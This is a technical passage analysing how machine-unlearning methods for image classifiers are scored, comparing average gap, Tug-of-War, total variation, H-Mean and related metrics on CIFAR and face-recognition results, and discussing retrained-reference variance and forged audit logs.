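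Zhou and colleagues do not report an average gap, so the values below are a new calculation from their CIFAR-10 results. The middle columns give the distance from the retrained model in percentage points. "Bad Teacher" means the version without remaining data.

| Model | Forget training | Retain training | Retain test | Attack success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
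| Bad Teacher | 1.98 | 7.77 | 8.07 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.28 | 9.66 | 10.64 | 0.22 | 5.20 |
| Random Label | 0.10 | 9.34 | 13.02 | 0 | 5.62 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 12.36 | 3.51 | 5.18 | 7.56 | 7.15 |
| Original model | 100 | 0 | 0.11 | 99.08 | 49.80 |
| Fisher Forget | 68.94 | 42.67 | 35.47 | 59.50 | 51.65 |

DELETE is clearly closest. The order of the next four depends on choices that the average conceals.

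### Choices inside the average

The ranking depends partly on which metrics are included. The usual four leave out forget test accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues also report. Bad Teacher does worst of these four methods on it, at 18.80%. Adding it as a fifth metric moves Bad Teacher from first place to third, at 7.43, behind Random Label at 4.81 and Boundary Shrink at 5.06, and just ahead of Learn to Unlearn at 7.44.

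Leaving out a metric can also change how methods rank. When a whole class is removed, the standard membership inference attack largely repeats what forget training accuracy already measures, so the usual average counts much the same failure twice. Without the attack, the average is 7.02 for Learn to Unlearn and 7.49 for Random Label, which reverses their order.

Giving the forgetting and retention metrics equal weight is also a choice, and nothing in the formula justifies it over other weightings. Learn to Unlearn still recognises 618 of the forgotten class's training images, while Random Label correctly classifies about 1,170 fewer test images of the other classes. A person who asked for erasure would mind the first failure more, and the remaining users would mind the second. If the two retention metrics together carry more than about 71% of the weight, Learn to Unlearn moves from last place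 to first. If the two forgetting metrics carry more than about 84%, Random Label comes first.

The average gap uses absolute differences, so it counts a score above the retrained model's the same as one equally far below it. In the experiment with a frozen last layer, DELETE's retain test accuracy was 95.44%, 0.32 points above the retrained model's 95.12%. In the main experiment it was 0.17 points below. The average gap is 0.08 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so the more accurate model gets the worse score. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate retraining, since the extra accuracy might come from features learned from the forgotten class. But a company that only wants to remove the class and preserve performance on the others has no reason to count the extra accuracy as an error.

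For subclasses, the absolute difference can also hide over-forgetting. If the retrained model's accuracy is 24%, accuracies of 17% and 31% are both seven points away, although the first model has forgotten too much and the second too little. A table of signed differences for each metric would distinguish the two cases.

### Tug-of-War

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, multiply the gaps instead of averaging them. Their score, Tug-of-War (ToW), is

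ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) × (1 − Δ_retain) × (1 − Δ_test)

where each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy from the retrained model, written as a fraction. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. *LoReUn* (2025) reports it as a percentage.

For Bad Teacher in the running example, using retain test accuracy for the last term, the score is

(1 − 0.0198) × (1 − 0.0777) × (1 − 0.0807) = 0.831

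When all three gaps are small, the product is close to 1 minus their sum, so it ranks methods almost as their average would. The two rankings can differ when one gap is very large. The original model still classifies every training image it should forget correctly, which makes the first factor zero, so its score is zero however well it does elsewhere. Fisher Forget scores 0.115, but its average gap is slightly larger than the original model's, so the average reverses their order. When a whole class must be forgotten, the product's order is easier to defend, because a model that nobody has changed should not get credit for good retention.

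*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) adds a variant, ToW-MIA, which replaces the forget-accuracy gap with the gap in attack results. Applied to the same four methods, the scores give three different winners:

| Method | Average gap, four metrics | Average gap with forget test accuracy | ToW (%) | ToW-MIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | **4.59** | 7.43 | **83.1** | 84.3 |
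| Boundary Shrink | 5.20 | 5.06 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Random Label | 5.62 | **4.81** | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 7.15 | 7.44 | 80.2 | **84.6** |

Learn to Unlearn ranks last on both average gaps and narrowly first on ToW-MIA. Its attack success of 7.56% is closer to the target than its forget accuracy of 12.36%, and its retention is the best of the four. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, says the field has hardly discussed how to combine metrics and that there is no clear reason to prefer one proposal in advance. Publishing the gaps separately lets readers choose their own weights.

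Zhao and colleagues designed their score to study what makes some forgetting requests harder than others. They chose sets of 3,000 images whose features were mixed to different degrees with those of the remaining images, and found that every method scored lower when the two were more mixed. SalUn and random relabelling did especially badly. The suggested cause is that forcing a forgotten image towards a wrong label also pushes similar retained images towards that label.

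### Comparing whole outputs

Every score so far uses accuracies or attack results, which can match a retrained model's even when the two models behave differently. Vahedifar and colleagues tested the removal of individual CIFAR-100 images from a small convolutional network. The retrained model classified 69.5% of the removed images correctly and SalUn's model 74.9%, but the U-LiRA attack distinguished the two models' outputs with an AUC of 89.45%. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random output from one model above a random output from the other, so the ideal is 50%. LwU, the researchers' own method, had an accuracy of 95.6%, 26 points too high, but its AUC of 55.1% was much closer to the ideal.

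They conclude that forget accuracy is a poor proxy for forgetting. SalUn's result supports this, but LwU's also shows a weakness in the attack. A rule that looked only at whether each label was correct would have an AUC of

½ × (95.6 + 30.5) = 63%

because LwU gets 95.6% right and the retrained model gets 30.5% wrong. U-LiRA did worse than this simple rule, so its 55.1% does not show that LwU is close to retraining. The attack caught a difference that accuracy missed in SalUn, and accuracy caught one that the attack mostly missed in LwU.

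A more direct approach is to compare all the probabilities that the two models give for the same image. The total-variation distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

It is 0 when the outputs are identical and 1 when the models put all their probability on different classes. Suppose automobile is the forgotten class and three classes remain. For one automobile photograph, the models give these probabilities:

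| Class | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ship | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The differences add up to 1.20, so the distance is 0.60. Neither model can answer "automobile", so forget accuracy is zero for both, and so is the accuracy gap. The standard attack, which uses confidence in the true label, would also give the same result for both models. The distance reflects the change from truck to frog, and it would reflect a change in confidence even if truck remained the top prediction.

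Wang and colleagues average this distance over the forgotten images and call the result unlearning total variation (UTV):

UTV = (1 / |D_f|) × Σ_{x in D_f} TV(p_retrained(x), p_unlearned(x))

The paper's published values are below, beside its U-LiRA accuracies. The three methods whose names begin with RW are the paper's own. They all divide the forgotten class's probability among the remaining classes, but differ in whether they train the whole network, two of its layers or two added layers.

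| Method | UTV (ideal 0) | U-LiRA accuracy (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| RWFT-2-O (two layers) | 0.0227 | 68.0 |
| RWFT-O (whole network) | 0.0252 | 71.12 |
| RW-A (added layers) | 0.0430 | 73.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0480 | 84.47 |
| SalUn | 0.0494 | 97.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0620 | 72.57 |
| Random labels | 0.0898 | 96.79 |
| SVD | 0.1883 | 79.30 |

RWFT-2-O has the lowest distance, although the paper's caption lists RWFT-O as the best. The paper's own methods do well on both measures, but the two measures rank most of the other methods differently. SalUn's distance is about a quarter of SVD's, yet the attack recognises SalUn's outputs far more easily.

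The absolute size of these values is hard to interpret because the paper's formula doesn't fix the scale of TV. On the half-sum scale above, a UTV of 0.0494 would mean that SalUn's average probability for every class was within five percentage points of the retrained model's. That is hard to reconcile with SalUn's later MIA-NN score, which was far below the retrained models'. Averaging over classes instead of taking a half-sum would make every value smaller.

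A reader would also need to know the UTV between two retrained models. Retrained models also differ from each other on individual pictures, so a perfect unlearning method should match that distance rather than zero.

### The reference varies between runs

A retrained model depends on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the target as a distribution of models. Under their formal definition, an unlearning method succeeds with parameters ε and δ if, for every set B of possible models,

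P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in B) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Exact unlearning means that ε and δ are both zero. A table with one retrained model contains a single draw from that distribution.

Zhou and colleagues list a retain test accuracy of 95.20% for the retrained CIFAR-10 model in two tables and 95.12% in the table for the frozen-layer experiment. That experiment's setup may explain some of the difference. The difference is only about seven test images, but DELETE's whole gap to the retrained model in the main table is about 15. That gap would fall from 0.17 points to 0.09 if it were measured against 95.12%.

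Wang and colleagues' results suggest larger variation on CIFAR-100. They retrained a ResNet-18 without each of ten classes, and the retain accuracies averaged 77.25% with a spread of 0.62 points. The original model's retain accuracy had a spread of 0.14 points over the same ten choices. The choice of which class to exclude from the average therefore explains little of the 0.62 points, and most of it probably comes from differences between training runs. If so, DELETE's 1.07-point gap on CIFAR-100 is less than twice the typical variation between retrained models, and comparing it with a different retrained model could have made the gap much larger or smaller.

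This variation is not visible in tables because they compare the retrained model with itself, which makes its average gap zero and its Tug-of-War score 1 by definition. If the variation is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two independent runs differ by 1.13σ on average, or 0.70 points for σ = 0.62. Adding a second retrained model as its own row would show readers which gaps are too small to be meaningful.

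Several 2026 papers repeat their experiments and report a spread with each mean, but they vary different things. Vahedifar and colleagues used three random seeds, and Dolgova and Stich used five runs that included the retrained model. Cai and colleagues averaged over ten choices of class, which mixes the variation between classes with the variation between runs. A spread over seeds can change how a gap is interpreted. For example, Vahedifar and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model forgot the class in two runs but not in the third.

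A small number of runs still gives wide confidence intervals. Zhao and colleagues plot 95% intervals from three runs, or six for the relabelling methods, whose results varied more. Such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs and about one with six.

The gap also depends on whether researchers average the accuracies first or average the separate gaps. Suppose the retrained accuracy on a forgotten subclass is 24% and three unlearned models score 4%, 24% and 44%. Their mean accuracy is 24%, so the gap between the means is zero, but the mean of the three separate gaps is 13.3 points. For a whole class, both calculations give the same answer because the target is zero and no accuracy can fall below it. On the remaining classes they can differ, and the mean of the separate gaps is a better guide to the gap a single forgetting request would produce.

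### Undertrained and missing references

A row labelled "Retrain" may not describe a properly trained model. In a face-recognition experiment that started from a network trained on 100 people and removed five of them, the retrained model identified the remaining people only 7.3% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the original network. The experimenters had trained it from random weights on a small set of retained images, for as few epochs as the unlearning methods, so that every row used the same resources. This makes the comparison of speed fair, and they acknowledged that the model was severely underfitted, but it is useless as a target for unlearning.

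The best unlearning method in that experiment scored 70.5% on the remaining people and 1.9% on the forgotten ones. These accuracies differ from the retrained model's by an average of 32.6 points. Random guessing among the 100 people would score about 1% on both, with an average gap of only 3.7 points. The experimenters avoided this misranking by using H-Mean to rank methods instead.

A simple check is to compare the retrained model's accuracy on the remaining classes with the original model's. Removing one class should leave this accuracy about the same or slightly higher. In the running example, it does, and the two models are 0.11 points apart. A fall of 63 points means the retraining failed.

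In deployment, there is usually no retrained model to serve as the reference, since a company that could afford to retrain would simply use the retrained model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* instead runs images that the original model never trained on through that model, then trains the unlearned model to give similar outputs on the forgotten images. This suits the removal of individual images, the paper's main subject. It would fail for a whole class, because the original model also recognises new pictures of that class. In the running example it labels 97% of them correctly, so training towards those outputs would mostly preserve the recognition that unlearning is supposed to remove.

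A laboratory can still measure the gap in advance and assume the method will work similarly on a company's model. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a retrained model in this way, as an empirical reference, and explicitly does not claim that its unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one.

### Why a match does not prove removal

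DELETE's model was trained on all 5,000 images of the forgotten class, and its average gap is 0.04, so a small gap does not prove that a model never used the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even weights identical to a retrained model's would not prove it.

Their argument starts from the way networks train. Each step takes a small batch of b images and moves the weights w against the average gradient of the loss:

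w_new = w − η × (1/b) × Σ_i ∇L(w; x_i, y_i)

Here η is the step size. The update depends only on the average gradient, so two different batches with the same average change the weights identically.

Suppose a company wants to convince an auditor that it retrained a model without a certain photograph. It supplies a log of the weights and the batch at every training step. The auditor recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small tolerance of the recorded weights. A dishonest company could edit its original log, replacing every batch that contains the photograph with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same gradient. The edited log would pass, although the company had not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

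If forging works, the same weights could have come from training with or without the photograph. An untouched model would then satisfy any definition of unlearning that requires only that retraining could have produced its weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran, with outsiders able to scrutinize it.

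Their experiments concern single data points, and forging the absence of a whole class looks much harder. The final layer normally adds a constant, the bias, to each class's logit. For the cat class, the average gradient of that bias over a batch is

(average probability of cat) − (share of images labelled cat)

Early in training, when the model gives cat a probability of about 10%, a batch with 20% cats has a gradient of about −0.10. A batch without cats can never have a negative gradient, so it cannot reproduce that step. Thudi and colleagues' general proof does not cover this case, because it concerns datasets drawn from the same distribution, and a dataset that lacks a class has a different distribution. An untouched model would also fail the simplest test, since it would still label cats as cats.

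The replies to Thudi and colleagues mostly concern how easily an auditor could spot a forged log. Baluta and colleagues argued that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so an auditor should accept no error, and proved that the existing attacks cannot achieve zero error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, considered that too strict when the auditor lacks the original hardware and software, because the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result slightly. They measured these harmless errors for several kinds of network and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who based the tolerance on the size of the harmless errors would catch those forgeries.

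That result covers only known attacks, and better ones may exist. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues show that finding an exact forgery means solving a system of linear equations that may have infinitely many solutions. Few of those solutions are usable, because the pixels must be valid and each image must have a single label. They conjecture that finding a usable one may be computationally infeasible.

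*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds how rare forgeries are. If ε is the permitted error, d the number of values in a data point and r the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient, the bound on the size of the forging set scales as

ε^((d − r)/2)

With d − r = 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. Rarity makes an accidental forgery very unlikely, but it protects less against someone who deliberately searches for one.

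*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes an auditable unlearning procedure. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. One attack replaces each forgotten image with the most similar remaining image of the same class. When a whole class is removed, no such image remains, which is another sign that single-class unlearning is harder to forge.

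Proofs of this kind would let a company show that it had retrained the model, making it unnecessary to measure the gap. For an approximate method such as DELETE, a proof would show only that the company ran DELETE as described. Tests of the resulting model would still be needed to show whether this removed the influence of the class.

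## The harmonic mean of retention and forgetting

The average gap and Tug-of-War both need a properly retrained model. H-Mean needs only the original model and the unlearned one. It combines accuracy on the remaining classes, R, with the drop in accuracy on the forgotten class, D:

H-Mean = 2RD / (R + D)

In the running example, R is retain test accuracy, and D is forget test accuracy before unlearning minus forget test accuracy after it.

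### Where the formula comes from

The score comes from research on lifelong learning, in which a network learns one group of classes after another and normally tries to keep them all. Shibata, Irie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Selective Forgetting*, wanted such a network to lose chosen classes along the way. An office entrance system, for example, has no need to remember the faces of staff who have moved to another department. No existing measure covered both keeping and deleting, so they combined two standard ones:

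S = 2AF / (A + F)

A is the accuracy on the classes to keep, averaged over the tasks so far. F is the drop in accuracy on the classes to delete, measured from the network's best earlier accuracy on each task and averaged in the same way.

In their CIFAR-100 results, S was much lower for methods that did poorly on either retention or forgetting. A method designed to preserve everything had a retention score A of 79.05% but a forgetting score F of only 9.67%, giving an S of 17.23. A network with no protection against forgetting had an A of 39.66% and an F of 74.62%, giving an S of 51.79. Their own method did well on both and had an S of 79.60.

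Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, adapted the score to a series of erasure requests and named it H-Mean. They measure the drop in accuracy from just before the current request, so the score covers only the classes that this request removes. They report accuracy on previously forgotten classes in a separate column. In one experiment, each of four requests was to remove 20 people from a face-recognition model. After the second request, a variant of SCRUB had a slightly higher H-Mean than GS-LoRA, the researchers' own method (69.1 against 68.4). But the SCRUB variant again recognised people from the first request 9.0% of the time, while GS-LoRA never did.

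Zhou and colleagues took H-Mean from that work and specified test images for both parts. Their retrained CIFAR-10 model has a retain test accuracy of 95.20%, and forget test accuracy falls from 97.00% to zero, so

H-Mean = 2 × 95.20 × 97.00 / (95.20 + 97.00) = 96.09

### Why a harmonic mean

A method can easily do well on half of the task by leaving the model unchanged, which keeps all its accuracy on the remaining classes, or by destroying the model, which guarantees that it forgets. The harmonic mean is zero in both cases because the product RD is zero.

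Zhao, Ni and colleagues observed both failures. With one setting of GS-LoRA, training left every weight unchanged. The model kept an accuracy of 74.63% on the remaining people, but its H-Mean was 0.00. In another experiment, they used SCRUB to remove 50 of 100 people, and the resulting model recognised nobody, so its H-Mean was also zero. The arithmetic mean would have been about 37 in both cases.

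The flattened variant of DELETE is a less extreme case. It forgets the class completely, with accuracy on that class dropping by 97.00 points, but it classifies only 18.81% of the other test images correctly. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers is 57.9, and the harmonic mean is 31.5. H-Mean can never be more than twice the smaller of its two parts.

Rearranging the formula shows how it differs from a plain average:

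H-Mean = (R + D)/2 − (R − D)² / (2(R + D))

The subtracted term penalizes imbalance between retention and drop. It is 26.4 points for the flattened variant, 0.5 for Random Label and less than 0.01 for the retrained model. H-Mean therefore falls well below the average of retention and drop when a method does very badly on one of them, but is close to that average for methods that work reasonably well.

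### How much each point counts

The partial derivatives give the effect of a small change in either part:

∂H/∂R = 2D² / (R + D)²

∂H/∂D = 2R² / (R + D)²

H-Mean is more sensitive to changes in the smaller of retention (R) and drop (D). For the retrained CIFAR-100 model, where R is 77.64 and D is 67.00, one more point of retention adds 0.43 to H-Mean and one more point of drop adds 0.58. On CIFAR-10, R and D are nearly equal, so one more point of either adds about half a point.

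The difference is much larger when counted in images, because the forgotten class has far fewer test images than the remaining classes combined. On CIFAR-100, correctly classifying one more image of the forgotten class lowers H-Mean as much as misclassifying about 133 more images of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent number is about nine.

A few images can therefore decide a method's rank. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher, run without remaining data, still correctly classifies three test images of the forgotten class. It has an H-Mean of 67.49 and ranks seventh among the nine methods that Zhou and colleagues ran this way. If it had misclassified those three images as well, it would have scored 69.12, second only to DELETE.

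The scores at the top of the table are just as close. On CIFAR-10, DELETE has an H-Mean of 96.00 and SCRUB, which did use the remaining data, has 95.96. Both methods forget the class completely, so the difference comes from about eight of the 9,000 other test images. Zhou and colleagues plotted the spread of the two test accuracies over five runs, but their tables give no spread for H-Mean.

### A ceiling set by the original model

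A model can lose only the accuracy that it had. If the original model recognised a fraction a of the forgotten class's test images, the drop cannot exceed a, and the best possible score is

maximum H-Mean = 2Ra / (R + a)

The original model's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 class was 67.00%, so the retrained model scores 71.93. If that accuracy had been 90%, the same retention and the same complete forgetting would have scored 83.4. Even a model that classified every remaining image correctly could not have scored above 80.2 with the chosen class. The low CIFAR-100 scores therefore partly reflect the original model's low accuracy on that class.

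The same effect distorts the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed larger groups of classes:

| CIFAR-100 classes removed | Original accuracy on them | H-Mean, retrained model | H-Mean, DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.00 | 71.93 | 71.47 |
| 2 | 78.00 | 78.04 | 77.39 |
| 5 | 76.80 | 77.70 | 77.28 |
| 10 | 78.80 | 78.94 | 77.95 |
| 20 | 77.40 | 78.85 | 77.72 |

DELETE's harmonic mean rises by six points when it forgets two classes instead of one, almost entirely because the two classes have a higher starting accuracy. Its retention barely changes, from 76.57% to 76.78%.

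The choice of class can matter even more. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the original ResNet-18's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 class to be forgotten averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. With retention fixed at 77.64%, the ceiling is about 65 when that accuracy is one standard deviation below the mean and about 87 when it is one above. That range is far wider than the differences between most methods.

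Sampling error in the original accuracy has a similar effect. An accuracy of 67% on 100 images has a standard error of 4.7 points, which corresponds to about 2.7 points of H-Mean. Every method in the table starts from the same original model, so this error shifts all the scores together and matters mainly when readers compare scores from different papers.

The ceiling also complicates averages over several classes. Suppose retention is 77.64% and a method completely forgets two classes, one that began at 40% accuracy and one that began at 94%. The separate H-Means are 52.8 and 85.0, which average 68.9. Averaging the two accuracy drops first gives 67 points and an H-Mean of 71.9. Shibata and colleagues describe their final S as an average of the separate scores, but the values in their table match the harmonic mean of the averaged A and F.

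### Higher does not mean closer to retraining

Zhou and colleagues mark H-Mean with an upward arrow in their tables, meaning that higher is better. DELETE scores higher than the retrained model with a ViT-S network (74.89 against 74.52) and with a frozen last layer (96.21 against 96.05). It also scores higher on Swin-T, where the retrained model scores 82.73 and the paper gives two different results for DELETE, 82.89 and 83.15.

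In all these cases both models forget the class completely, and DELETE is slightly more accurate on the other classes. If the aim is to match retraining, its higher harmonic mean is a deviation from the target, as is its higher retain accuracy.

H-Mean is misleading when only part of a label is removed. In an experiment by Foster and colleagues, a model retrained without the sea pictures still gave 91.47% of them the right broad label. If the original model had been right on 97% of them, the drop would be 5.5 points, and the H-Mean of this correctly retrained model could not exceed 11. A method that suppressed the label entirely would score far higher. H-Mean therefore suits only cases where the target accuracy is zero.

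### Equal scores from different models

Random Label and Boundary Shrink have almost identical H-Means on CIFAR-10, 88.30 and 88.35. After Random Label, the classifier still correctly classifies 16 test images of the forgotten class, compared with 45 after Boundary Shrink. But it correctly classifies about 214 more images of the other classes after Boundary Shrink than after Random Label.

Models with the same score can differ more than this pair does. A CIFAR-10 model with an H-Mean of 88.35 could have forgotten the class completely and have a retain test accuracy of 81.1%, or it could have kept all of the original model's accuracy on the other classes and still recognise 14.7% of the forgotten class's pictures.

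Retention is itself an average, so H-Mean also hides damage to similar classes. In the aquarium-fish experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the accuracies of DELETE and the researchers' own method on the other fish differ by 75 points, but their H-Means, calculated from the published accuracies, are 83.8 and 84.2.

### Why H-Mean reverses the average-gap ranking

Among the four imperfect methods compared earlier, Bad Teacher ranks first and Learn to Unlearn last by average gap, but the two swap places under H-Mean.

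The two measures give different results because the usual average gap measures forgetting on training images, while H-Mean measures it on test images. Bad Teacher's model recognises far more of the test images than of the training images, so it looks good on the average gap and poor on H-Mean. Learn to Unlearn has the opposite pattern, and it also has the best retention of the four.

Recalculating H-Mean with the drop in forget training accuracy, and leaving retention as it was, tests this explanation:

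| Method | Average gap (lower is better) | H-Mean | H-Mean with the drop on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 4.59 | 82.42 | 92.25 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.20 | 88.35 | 91.52 |
| Random Label | 5.62 | 88.30 | 90.18 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 7.15 | 89.20 | 88.81 |

When computed on training images, H-Mean ranks the methods in the same order as the average gap does, so neither the harmonic formula nor the lack of a retrained model causes the reversal.

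Test images are the better choice for an erasure request, but an H-Mean calculated from them does not measure what the model retains about the training photographs. In the face-recognition test of Zhou and colleagues, SalUn has an H-Mean of 91.46, which looks respectable, but its model still identifies the person in 11% of the test photographs and 18.50% of the training photographs. The score does not include the training figure.

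### No test of membership or features

H-Mean depends only on which class has the highest probability for each test image. Two models with the same predictions therefore have the same score, even if an attacker could tell more easily from one model's probabilities which photographs were in the training data. Learn to Unlearn has the highest H-Mean of the four methods above and also the highest attack success, 7.56%.

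The score also does not measure what the network's features contain. Setting the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity at prediction time changes no weights, but it lowers the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on that class by 97.00 points and leaves its accuracy on the other classes at 95.31% or higher. The model's H-Mean is therefore at least 96.15, higher than that of both DELETE (96.00) and the retrained model (96.09).

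### Other summary scores

Some researchers replace the drop with the error on the forgotten classes, which is 100 minus the accuracy after unlearning. *Black-Box Forgetting* (Kuwana, Shibata et al., 2024) uses the harmonic mean of this error and the accuracy on the remaining classes. Its method makes CLIP forget 40% of the classes by adjusting only the text prompt, without access to the model's weights. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes.

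Using the error removes the ceiling, since complete forgetting always counts as 100, but it also gives an untouched model credit for its existing mistakes. Unmodified CLIP misclassifies 31.17% of the images in the CIFAR-100 classes to be forgotten, so it scores 42.14 before any unlearning. It scores 46.30 on a dataset of bird species, which it often misclassifies, and only 2.31 on a set of 30 ImageNet classes, which it rarely misclassifies. The method of Kuwana and colleagues reaches 80.99 on CIFAR-100, but the same model would score 66.5 if the drop were used instead of the error.

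The error also fits their stated aim poorly. They want predictions for forgotten classes to be close to random, so that the outputs do not reveal which classes are missing. Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%, but a model that always avoids the right answer has an error of 100% and scores higher.

Kim, Lee and Woo (2023), in *Layer Attack Unlearning*, use an exponential formula, the Unlearning Score. With r for retain test accuracy and f for forget test accuracy, both as fractions,

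Unlearning Score = (exp(r) + exp(1 − f) − 2) / (2(e − 1))

The score is 1 for a model that is perfect on the remaining classes and never recognises the forgotten one. Kim and colleagues chose exponentials so that improvements count for more at high accuracy than at low.

That choice favours imbalance, which a harmonic mean penalises. A perfect classifier that has forgotten nothing (r = 1, f = 1) scores 0.50, while a model that has half-succeeded at both tasks (r = 0.5, f = 0.5) scores 0.38. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Kim and colleagues with ResNet-18, the original model scores 0.4575 and Fisher Forgetting 0.3945. H-Mean would reverse that ranking, giving the original model 0 and Fisher Forgetting 49.4.

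The table below applies the three formulas to the results of Zhou and colleagues, with the Unlearning Score multiplied by 100:

| Model | H-Mean (drop) | Harmonic mean with error | Unlearning Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 5.8 | 47.3 |
| Original, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Flattened DELETE, CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Retrained, CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
| Retrained, CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 87.4 | 84.2 |

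Only H-Mean gives every untouched model a zero. In exchange, its score for perfect forgetting varies most between the two datasets.

A newer score subtracts instead of averaging. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) removes a person's identity from a prompt-driven model and reports

AWUS = target erasure − collateral damage

The second term covers unintended changes for similar identities and for generic prompts. A face-specific version uses face comparison to determine which identities are similar. The task differs from classification and the numbers are not comparable with H-Mean, but the second term accounts for damage to similar classes that an overall average hides.

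### The case for a single number

Kim and colleagues argue that two methods are hard to compare using two accuracies when one forgets better and the other retains better. Tuning makes the problem worse. They tried five values of one setting on twelve combinations of network and dataset, which produced 60 pairs of accuracies. Choosing a setting from these pairs requires a rule for trading one accuracy against the other, and a published formula at least makes that rule explicit.

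Two methods can often be compared without weighing retention against forgetting. Learn to Unlearn has higher retention than Bad Teacher and lower test accuracy on the forgotten class, so any sensible score combining the two would rank it higher. A reader can see the same ranking from the two columns.

The formula decides the order only when each method is better at something. Random Label, Boundary Shrink and Learn to Unlearn are such a case, because the methods that retain more also forget less. A weighted harmonic mean shows how fragile their order is:

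weighted H-Mean = 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/D)

Here w is the weight on retention, and w = 0.5 gives the ordinary H-Mean. Learn to Unlearn ranks first at equal weights, but Random Label ranks first if forgetting has more than about 56% of the weight.

A single number is therefore useful for tuning one method, where the researcher can state the preferred balance between retention and forgetting in advance. It is weaker evidence that one published method is better than another, unless that method does better on both accuracies.

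### Dividing by the retrained model's score

The ceiling has an obvious repair, which is to divide each H-Mean by the retrained model's. The last two columns give the result as a percentage:

| Model | H-Mean, CIFAR-10 | H-Mean, CIFAR-100 | Share of retrained score, CIFAR-10 | Share of retrained score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 96.00 | 71.47 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 89.20 | 68.61 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
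| Boundary Shrink | 88.35 | 67.72 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| Random Label | 88.30 | 66.49 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Bad Teacher | 82.42 | 67.49 | 85.8 | 93.8 |

After division, every method except DELETE comes closer to retraining on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although every method's raw score is much worse on CIFAR-100.

Dividing the harmonic mean by the retrained model's score does not fully correct for the ceiling set by the class's original accuracy. Suppose a method forgets a CIFAR-100 class completely, but its retention is ten points lower than the retrained model's. Its score is then about 5% below the retrained model's if the class's original accuracy was 40%, and about 7% below if it was 90%.

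Dividing each part separately works better. Let R′ be the unlearned model's retention divided by the retrained model's, and let D′ be the drop divided by the original accuracy on the forgotten class. The harmonic mean of R′ and D′ is 0 for an untouched model and 100% for the retrained one. The ten-point loss now gives a score of 93.1%, whatever the original accuracy on the forgotten class was.

Neither version prevents a model from scoring above 100%, as DELETE would on ViT-S. Replacing R′ with 1 minus the relative distance from the retrained model's retention would count that excess as an error and lower DELETE's score to 99.5%. Dividing every H-Mean in a table by the same number cannot change their order, so the reversal against the average gap remains. The division also adds no information about similar classes, membership or features.

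Dividing a method's H-Mean by that of the retrained reference also makes a good reference necessary again. In the face-recognition experiment of Zhao, Ni and colleagues, the undertrained reference has an H-Mean of 13.2 after five people are removed, and GS-LoRA has 69.3. GS-LoRA would therefore score 525% of retraining.

When only one class is removed, a company can use the original model's retention in place of the retrained model's. The two are nearly equal, and DELETE's CIFAR-100 score changes only from 99.3% to 99.2%. The substitution fails for larger groups of classes, because retraining then raises accuracy on the remaining classes. When twenty CIFAR-100 classes are removed, DELETE's retention is 102% of the original model's but about 99% of the retrained model's.

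## Forgetting confined to the output layer

A classifier can score almost perfectly on accuracy, the standard membership inference attack and H-Mean without losing anything it learned from the forgotten class. The clearest example is the original CIFAR-10 model with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity at prediction time. It still computes the same 512 features for each image of that class as it did before the change.

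### What a blocked model scores

Blocking makes both forget accuracies zero and cannot lower accuracy on the other nine classes. The standard membership inference attack also detects nothing if it uses confidence in the true class, because that confidence is exactly zero for every forgotten image.

| Metric | Blocked model | DELETE | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget training accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
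| Forget test accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retain training accuracy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retain test accuracy | at least 95.31 | 95.03 | 95.20 |
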